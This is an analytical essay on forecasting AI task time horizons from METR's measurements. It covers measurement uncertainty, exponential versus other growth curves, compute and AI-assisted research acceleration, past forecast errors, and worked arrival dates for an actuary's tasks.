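Every forecast date comes from extending the trend in time horizons, and the newest points on that trend are the least certain. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks the model usually completes and longer ones it usually fails. It had few long tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 usually failed. METR's suite had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take humans more than eight hours, and Cotra reports that the model completed 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

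### What METR can still measure

With so few failures among the longest tasks, the results set almost no upper limit on the horizon, which is why its confidence interval ran from about 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, that adding or removing one task could have changed the estimate from 14.5 hours to eight or 20. (METR later corrected a fitting mistake, which reduced the 14.5 hours to 12.)

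In Barry's analysis for METR, leaving out the public tasks, about 15 percent of the total, cut the model's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the drop came from the few machine learning problems in RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry suspects the drop just shows how much a handful of tasks can matter. The estimate also fell, from 12 hours to nine, when he counted every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a success, even though this improved the model's results. Without failures on short tasks, the fitted curve became steeper.

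These differences are so large that nobody can tell from the February and November figures alone whether growth slowed during 2026. If the longest horizon rose from 12 hours in February to 40 hours on 20 November, it doubled every 5.5 months, but if it started at 7 hours 11 minutes, it doubled every 3.8 months. The 3.6-month figure is less sensitive to any single estimate because it is a trend rather than a comparison of two models.

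Changing the mix of tasks also affects the measured trend. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR moved to new testing software at the same time, but it got similar results when it ran the same tasks on the old and new software, so the change in tasks probably explains most of the drop. METR had no strict rule for choosing the tasks. Starting from a 40-hour horizon, the shorter doubling time brings the forecast for a 1,800-hour task forward by six months, even though no AI system had improved.

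The November 2026 suite restores the missing upper limit by adding tasks far longer than the old maximum of 30 hours, but how long those tasks take people remains uncertain. Lee reports that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Three attempts at each of 30 such tasks would cost at least $720,000, and few experienced programmers can leave their jobs for the month that one attempt takes.

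Estimated task times can also make the growth rate appear to change where the old and new task suites meet. If METR's estimates for the new tasks were twice the true times, the 40-hour horizon would be about 20 hours, and the doubling time since February would be 13 months. If the estimates are too short, growth was faster than it appears. In the title of their November update, Kinniment and colleagues describe capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

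### Three curves through the same points

On an exponential curve, every doubling takes the same time. On a faster-than-exponential curve, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the next doubling takes τ months and each later one takes r times as long as its predecessor, with r below 1, infinitely many doublings fit into

τ / (1 − r)

months. With τ at 3.6 months and r at 0.95, the horizon becomes infinite after 72 months, or six years.

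A logistic growth curve levels off at a maximum, L:

H(t) = L / (1 + (L / H₀ − 1) × 2^(−t/τ))

While the horizon is far below L, this is almost exponential. The table shows an invented example of each curve, all passing through 40 hours in November 2026.

| | Exponential, doubling every 3.6 months | Each doubling 5% quicker | Levelling off at 400 hours | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 24 minutes | 49 minutes | 26 minutes | 39 minutes (o1) |
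| November 2025 | 4.0 hours | 5.0 hours | 4.4 hours | 5.3 hours (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| November 2027 | 400 hours | 470 hours | 210 hours | |
| November 2028 | 4,100 hours | 9,600 hours | 370 hours | |

The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 2.8 to 12.2 hours, so all three curves fit it, but by November 2028 they differ 26-fold. One reason METR gives for not fitting a logistic curve yet is that small differences in early data produce very different maximums. In the example, raising the maximum from 400 hours to 4,000 only lowers the value for November 2025 from 4.4 hours to 4.0.

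The choice of curve matters little for tasks not much longer than today's horizon. The horizon reaches 160 hours after about seven months on the exponential and the faster curve, and nine on the curve that levels off. It reaches 1,800 hours after 20 months on the exponential and 18 on the faster curve, but never does on the curve that levels off.

### The argument for an infinite horizon

Some forecasters expect time horizons to grow faster than exponentially, for a reason that doesn't depend on the data. If an AI system eventually does better than people on tasks of every length, its horizon, judged against people, will be infinite. An exponential curve is finite on every date, so the horizon would have to grow faster than exponentially before such a system arrived.

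The conclusion depends on judging AI against people. METR instead defines the horizon by a 50% success rate, which people don't reach on long tasks either. An AI system could therefore beat people at every task length and still have a finite horizon. The argument also doesn't establish when the curve would bend. If the curve stayed exponential until the horizon passed 10,000 hours, the bend would come too late to affect forecasts for almost any occupational task.

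Cotra suggests that the bend could come much sooner if long projects are really collections of shorter ones. AI agents that consistently complete 80-hour tasks could then make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing the others. Debugging one failing test takes about an hour and can't sensibly be divided among several workers, because each action depends on the last. But a month-long software project usually can be divided, and a project that takes years of work nearly always is.

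She thinks this probably won't work completely, since people on a project benefit from understanding all of it. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs that understanding might take two months. Also, "consistently" requires more than a 50% success rate. Horizons at 80% success are about one-fifth as long as at 50%, so an 80-hour horizon at 80% corresponds to a 400-hour horizon at 50%. That would arrive around November 2027 if horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months.

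### Reasons for a slowdown

Training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model, grew three- to fourfold a year. Over the same period, horizons doubled every seven months, which is a little over threefold a year. AI companies can't sustain that growth in compute indefinitely, because it would cost trillions of dollars by the early 2030s.

The faster growth since 2024 may have a more temporary cause. Epoch AI found that several measures of AI capability sped up around the release of the first reasoning models, which companies train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Reinforcement learning initially used a small share of training compute, so companies could expand it much faster than total training compute. If it starts at 10 percent of the total and grows tenfold a year while the total grows 3.5-fold, its share reaches 29 percent after one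 year and 82 percent after two. After that, it can grow little faster than the total. If time horizons grow at the same rate as reinforcement learning compute, their doubling time would then rise from 3.6 months to between six and seven.

Long training tasks may also become scarce. If the computing power an attempt uses is proportional to the time the task takes a person, one attempt at a 160-hour task uses as much as 960 attempts at ten-minute tasks, and it may yield only a single pass or fail to learn from. Someone must also build the long task and find a way to score it. The shortage matters less if training on short tasks makes each step of a long one more reliable, as it seems to have done so far.

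A single model can also make the trend look faster than it is. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, considers whether Anthropic used more compute for that model than its earlier trend implied. According to leaked information, the model belongs to a new tier larger than Claude Opus. If Anthropic did use more compute than the trend implied, later models may improve more slowly as compute returns to trend.

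A lack of money has not limited the trend so far. According to *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. The companies can spend that revenue on more compute, but they also need enough chips and electricity.

### From compute to horizons

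A simple model turns a compute forecast into a horizon forecast by assuming that the horizon is proportional to compute raised to a power a. If compute grows g-fold each year, then

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / (a × ln g)

Compute and horizons have grown at roughly the same rate on the long-run trend, which implies that a is about 1. The table uses that value and starts from 40 hours.

| Yearly growth in compute | Doubling time | Wait for a 160-hour task | Wait for an 1,800-hour task |
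|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5-fold | 6.6 months | 13 months | 3 years |
| 2-fold | 12 months | 2 years | 5.5 years |
| 1.5-fold | 20 months | 3.4 years | 9.4 years |

These waits are much longer than the 7 and 20 months implied by a 3.6-month doubling time. Slower compute growth would delay automation of the longest tasks the most.

However, this model would have underestimated recent growth. Horizons have lately grown about tenfold a year, which would require *a* = 1.8 if compute was still growing 3.5-fold a year. With that value, doubling compute each year would double the horizon every six and a half months instead of every 12. The results therefore depend heavily on whether the gains since 2024 came from lasting improvements in algorithms or from the temporary expansion of reinforcement learning.

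### AI doing AI research

Growth could speed up if AI takes over more of the research that improves AI. The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's benchmark results, compute, staffing and use of AI, and interviewed about 15 employees.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its estimate was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because the benchmarks had understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models.

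According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If so, a pace of 1.9 would have been about 1.2 without AI assistance. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The public horizon trend doesn't clearly show the acceleration. The latest doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, longer than the 89 days METR had found for models released between 2024 and January 2026. Both findings can be right, because one company can speed up without the whole field doing so, and the old suite's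 tasks were too short to measure the best models of 2026. Even so, a forecaster shouldn't halve the 3.6 months because of the assessment alone.

Whether AI research feeds on itself depends on two quantities. Let s be the fractional increase in research speed that each doubling of the horizon brings, and e the fractional increase in the research needed for the following doubling. Then

next doubling time = last doubling time × (1 + e) / (1 + s)

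If each doubling makes research about 5 percent faster and the work needed for the next one stays the same, the horizon follows the faster-than-exponential curve in the earlier table. If the work needed rises by 10 percent with each doubling, each doubling takes about 5 percent longer than the last, despite the help from AI. METR's assessment is evidence that s is positive at Anthropic, but it provides much less evidence about e.

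Forecasts of this feedback differ widely. An eight-parameter model by Thomas Kwa, published in METR's *Notes* in February 2026, predicts that AI will do 99 percent of AI research and development by around 2032. After the November assessment, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI without people, less than a year away. He acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear.

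### How earlier forecasts did

Among forecasts from 2025, the seven-month trend was far too slow, but two faster scenarios were too fast in the short run. Greenblatt had seen reasonably compelling arguments that a large expansion of reinforcement learning could produce an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, when GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. The faster-than-exponential line in *AI 2027* reached four hours at 80% success by the end of 2025. A comment in tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, called GPT-5's 25-minute horizon at 80% success strong evidence against the line and correctly doubted that any model would reach four hours by the end of the year.

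| Forecast | Predicted horizon | Measured horizon | Error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-month trend, March 2025 | 6 hours in November 2026 | About 40 hours | 2.7 too low |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | 4 hours at 80% success by the end of 2025 | About an hour | 2 too high |
| Greenblatt's fast scenario, early 2025 | 8 hours by August 2025 | 2.3 hours, or 3.6 on the later suite | 1.2 to 1.8 too high |
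| Cotra's median, January 2026 | 24 hours at the end of 2026 | About 40 hours in November | At least 0.7 too low |
| Cotra's revised guess, March 2026 | Over 100 hours at the end of 2026 | About 40 hours in November | Probably about 1 too high |

Cotra's first forecast did better than its median suggests, because she gave a one-in-five chance of a time horizon over 40 hours. Her revision, made after a single surprising result, seems to have gone too far. The forecasts in the table typically missed by one to three doublings within two years, or about four to 11 months of progress at the latest pace. Uncertainty about the measured horizons could explain much of the smaller errors, but not the failure of the seven-month trend.

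All five forecasts concern software tasks with checkable results. Epoch AI warns that progress on work that is harder to verify may not have sped up in the same way.

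## How the forecast date changes with the assumptions

Many forecasters have extended METR's trend, but very few have compared it with the lengths of occupational tasks and published the resulting dates. Those who did mostly left out the corrections for reliability, experience and field, which can move a date by years.

### Dates that forecasters have published

The broadest attempt covers the O*NET tasks that people can do remotely. Some forecasters asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, how long each task takes a person, and adjusted the prompt until its answers roughly matched their own estimates for a hundred tasks. About 80 percent of the tasks came out at eight hours or less. The forecasters compared these durations with METR's 50% horizon and assumed it would double every seven months. By their calculation, task length would stop being an obstacle for more than 60 percent of remote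 tasks in 2026, more than 80 percent in 2028 and nearly all by 2030. (They also give a much lower figure for 2026, nearly 20 percent.)

Some of the task durations are very uncertain. The estimate for researching a subject and publishing the findings ranges from 40 hours to a year, which the forecasters call a 216-fold difference. That ratio fits a calendar year, counting nights and weekends. A working year of 1,800 hours is only 45 times as long as 40 hours, so counting calendar hours instead of working hours would make the latest date for this task 16 months too late. A bigger problem is that few of the tasks take more than a week. If that means a working week, the 40-hour horizon reported for November 2026 already covers nearly all of them, yet people still do most of this work.

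Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) dates three tasks from one researcher's own job, and requires work good enough to use in practice. The researcher gave even odds that AI would succeed at these on its first try by the following dates:

| Task | Human time | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild an interactive website for an economic model | Several days | Late 2027 |
| Write an article from supplied data, with two rounds of comments | Not given | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
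| Move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites | About 2 hours | Mid-2028 |

The researcher used METR's trend for the website, then chose a later date because the task has many parts and some bugs would be hard to find. The researcher had no trend to extend for the article. Publishing the article takes the least time but has a later forecast date than the website, because AI time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's headline figures.

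The formula gives almost the same forecast for publishing. Dividing a five-hour horizon in February 2026 by 40 to 100 gives 3 to 7.5 minutes. Reaching two hours from there takes 4 to 5.3 doublings, which would happen between February and October 2028 at two doublings a year, or between April and September 2027 at one doubling every 3.6 months.

Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, date task lengths instead of particular tasks. They wanted to know when companies might build software that they now buy. They extended two trends in METR's data, one fitted since 2023, with a doubling time of 129 days, and a slower one fitted since 2019. These are their dates for a working month of 167 hours:

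| | 50% success | 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| Faster trend | September 2027 | September 2028 |
| Slower trend | November 2028 | August 2030 |

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues forecast that AI would reach the same task length, at 50% success, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. The newer forecast has already passed a small test. Malo and colleagues used only models released by April 2026, and their faster trend reached 40 hours in December 2026, a month after the reported date. Their slower trend reached it in November 2027. They also fitted a trend to models from before February 2025, and all eight later models had longer horizons than it predicted, typically 3.6 times as long.

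Other researchers have most of what a forecast needs but publish no future dates. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimated durations for nearly 18,000 tasks and discussed time horizons, but didn't compare the two. Dominski and colleagues rated tasks against past stages of AI, which they date to March 2023 (chatbots), January 2025 (reasoning models) and January 2026 (agents).

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, converts time horizons into the share of AI research work that can be automated. If the lengths of research tasks follow a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail of very long tasks, each doubling of the horizon automates the same fraction of the remaining work, with a central estimate of 60 percent. After three doublings, people would still have to do about 7 percent of the work they had to do at the start, or between 2 and 34 percent across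 the range of tail shapes that Tadepalli considers. The central estimate is based on the lengths of 96 METR test tasks, which METR chose to test AI rather than to represent a researcher's working week.

### Four of an actuary's tasks

An actuary's job shows how the corrections combine, since much of it is analytical office work outside software. The four tasks below have assumed durations for an experienced actuary:

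- answering an underwriter's question about a quote (1 hour)
- updating the premiums for an existing policy (8 hours)
- estimating the reserves for one line of insurance (80 hours)
- designing and pricing a new pension product (320 hours)

Each correction multiplies the horizon that the task requires. If k is the product of all the corrections, the formula becomes

arrival date = 20 November 2026 + τ × log₂(k × D / 40 hours)

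Requiring 80% success instead of 50% multiplies k by 5. Converting an experienced worker's time to a newcomer's multiplies k by 5 to 18, and the tables use 10. If AI's horizon is shorter for actuarial work than for software, k grows by another factor of 10 or 100. The first table assumes horizons double every 3.6 months. "Already" means before 20 November 2026.

| Corrections included | k | 1 hour | 8 hours | 80 hours | 320 hours |
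|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Already | Already | March 2027 | October 2027 |
| 80% success | 5 | Already | November 2026 | November 2027 | June 2028 |
| Also experience | 50 | December 2026 | November 2027 | November 2028 | June 2029 |
| Also a field 10 times behind | 500 | December 2027 | November 2028 | November 2029 | June 2030 |
| Field 100 times behind instead | 5,000 | December 2028 | November 2029 | November 2030 | June 2031 |

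The second table makes the same calculation with a doubling time of seven months.

| Corrections included | k | 1 hour | 8 hours | 80 hours | 320 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Already | Already | June 2027 | August 2028 |
| 80% success | 5 | Already | November 2026 | October 2028 | December 2029 |
| Also experience | 50 | January 2027 | October 2028 | October 2030 | December 2031 |
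| Also a field 10 times behind | 500 | January 2029 | October 2030 | September 2032 | November 2033 |
| Field 100 times behind instead | 5,000 | December 2030 | September 2032 | August 2034 | October 2035 |

### What moves the dates most

Each tenfold correction adds 3.3 doublings, which take 12 months at the faster pace and 23 months at the slower one. For the 80-hour reserve estimate, the corrections together add more than three and a half years at the faster pace and about seven years at the slower one.

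The doubling time matters more as the corrections accumulate, because it sets how long each doubling they add will take. Increasing it from 3.6 to 7 months delays the forecast date for the reserve estimate by three months with no corrections, and by almost three years with k at 500.

The gaps between the tasks' forecast dates are more certain than the dates themselves. A correction that applies to the whole job moves every task's date by the same amount, so the pension product always comes two doublings after the reserve estimate. That is seven months at the faster pace and 14 months at the slower one.

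The next table gives a plausible range for each input and its effect on the date if horizons double every 3.6 months. The factor of 2.3 for the current horizon comes from ErnestScribbler, and the factor of three for task length is a guess.

| Input | Range | Effect on the date | Measured or assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current horizon | 40 hours, or 2.3 times more or less | 4 months either way | Measured, but mostly with estimated human times |
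| Task length | 3 times more or less | 6 months either way | Assumed |
| Factor for 80% success | 4 to 5.6 | 1 month either way | Measured on METR's tests |
| Factor for experience | 5 to 18 | 3 months either way | Measured on four METR tasks, assumed for actuaries |
| Factor for the field | 10 to 100 | 6 months either way | Measured for computer use (40 to 100), assumed for actuarial work |
| Doubling time | 3.6 to 7 months | Up to 39 months later | Measured for software, assumed for actuarial work and for the future |

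Taking the middle of each range except the last gives a forecast date of May 2030 for the 80-hour task. If the first five errors are independent, they partly cancel out and together move that date by about 10 months either way (the square root of the sum of their squares). If they all go in the same direction, they move it by 20 months. Changing only the doubling time to seven months moves the date to August 2033. A forecaster with limited time should therefore work on the doubling time first, ideally by measuring it on actuarial work.

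### Corrections that overlap

Multiplying all the corrections together can count the same gap twice. If someone measures AI's horizon in a field using experienced workers' times, the result already accounts for the extra time that newcomers need. Multiplying by the experience factor as well would make the forecast too late.

Faisal reports that Naam compared tests with real work and put the 80% time horizons for real work at nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. The horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 to 41 times as long. If the companies' task times are how long their own researchers take, that gap already includes the effects of messy tasks, impossible tasks and the researchers' familiarity with the work.

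Suppose actuarial work has a 33-fold gap between tests and real work. With the factor of 5 for 80% success, k is 165, and the 80-hour task comes within reach in May 2029 at the faster pace. Multiplying k by the separate factor of 10 for experience would delay the date to May 2030 without any new evidence. A single measured gap is therefore better than a product of separate guesses, provided that it compares tests and real work at the same success rate.

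The factor of 10 for experience may be too large for long tasks, since adding about 80 minutes fits the results of METR's small test on its own code better than multiplying does. Without that factor, every date for the 80-hour task in the last three rows is about one year earlier at the faster pace and about two years earlier at the slower pace.

The date in the last row may be too late for another reason. At 80% success in a field 100 times behind software, the current horizon would be about five minutes of a newcomer's time. Fithian found that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer software tasks are hardly any harder for AI. If the same is true of actuarial tasks, the horizon could pass 30 minutes much sooner than the nine and a half months that the formula gives.

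A fixed k can also make a forecast too early if real work falls further behind METR's measured trend. Faisal reports that Naam found the gap between the original *AI 2027* scenario and real work had roughly tripled since June. If the gap between METR's trend and real work is also widening, the forecaster needs a separate doubling time for real work, because no fixed k will give the right dates for long.

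### The same tasks on a flat curve

Because Mertens and colleagues found a flat curve, it is more natural to forecast a success rate for each year than an arrival date. The next table gives the success rates from their equation for the leading models at the same four durations, counting minimally sufficient answers as successes.

| | 1 hour | 8 hours | 80 hours | 320 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
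| November 2026 | 82% | 77% | 71% | 67% |
| November 2028 | 91% | 88% | 85% | 82% |
| November 2030 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 91% |

The equation is fitted to measured ratings, but all the rates in the table are projections, and the two longest tasks are much longer than most of those in the survey.

The two approaches happen to give nearly the same dates for 80% success. On the 320-hour task, METR's trend reaches that rate in June 2028 at the faster pace with only the correction for 80% success, and the flat curve reaches it in July 2028. The dates differ more at higher success rates. On the one-hour task, METR's average curve reaches 95% success in October 2026, and the flat curve reaches it in June 2030.

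Reliability improves slowly on the flat curve. Mertens and colleagues found that failure rates halve every 2.2 to 2.8 years, whereas on METR's trend failures fall from 20 to 10 percent in about five months. An insurer that can tolerate a 20 percent failure rate would get similar dates from both methods, but one that can tolerate only 5 percent first has to decide which curve describes its work.

Stricter quality standards also lower the success rates. Mertens and colleagues project rates by 2030 of 85 to 96 percent for work of average quality and 78 to 91 percent for work better than an average worker's. For the pension product, these rates would measure how often AI writes an acceptable plan, not how often it completes the 320 hours of design and pricing.
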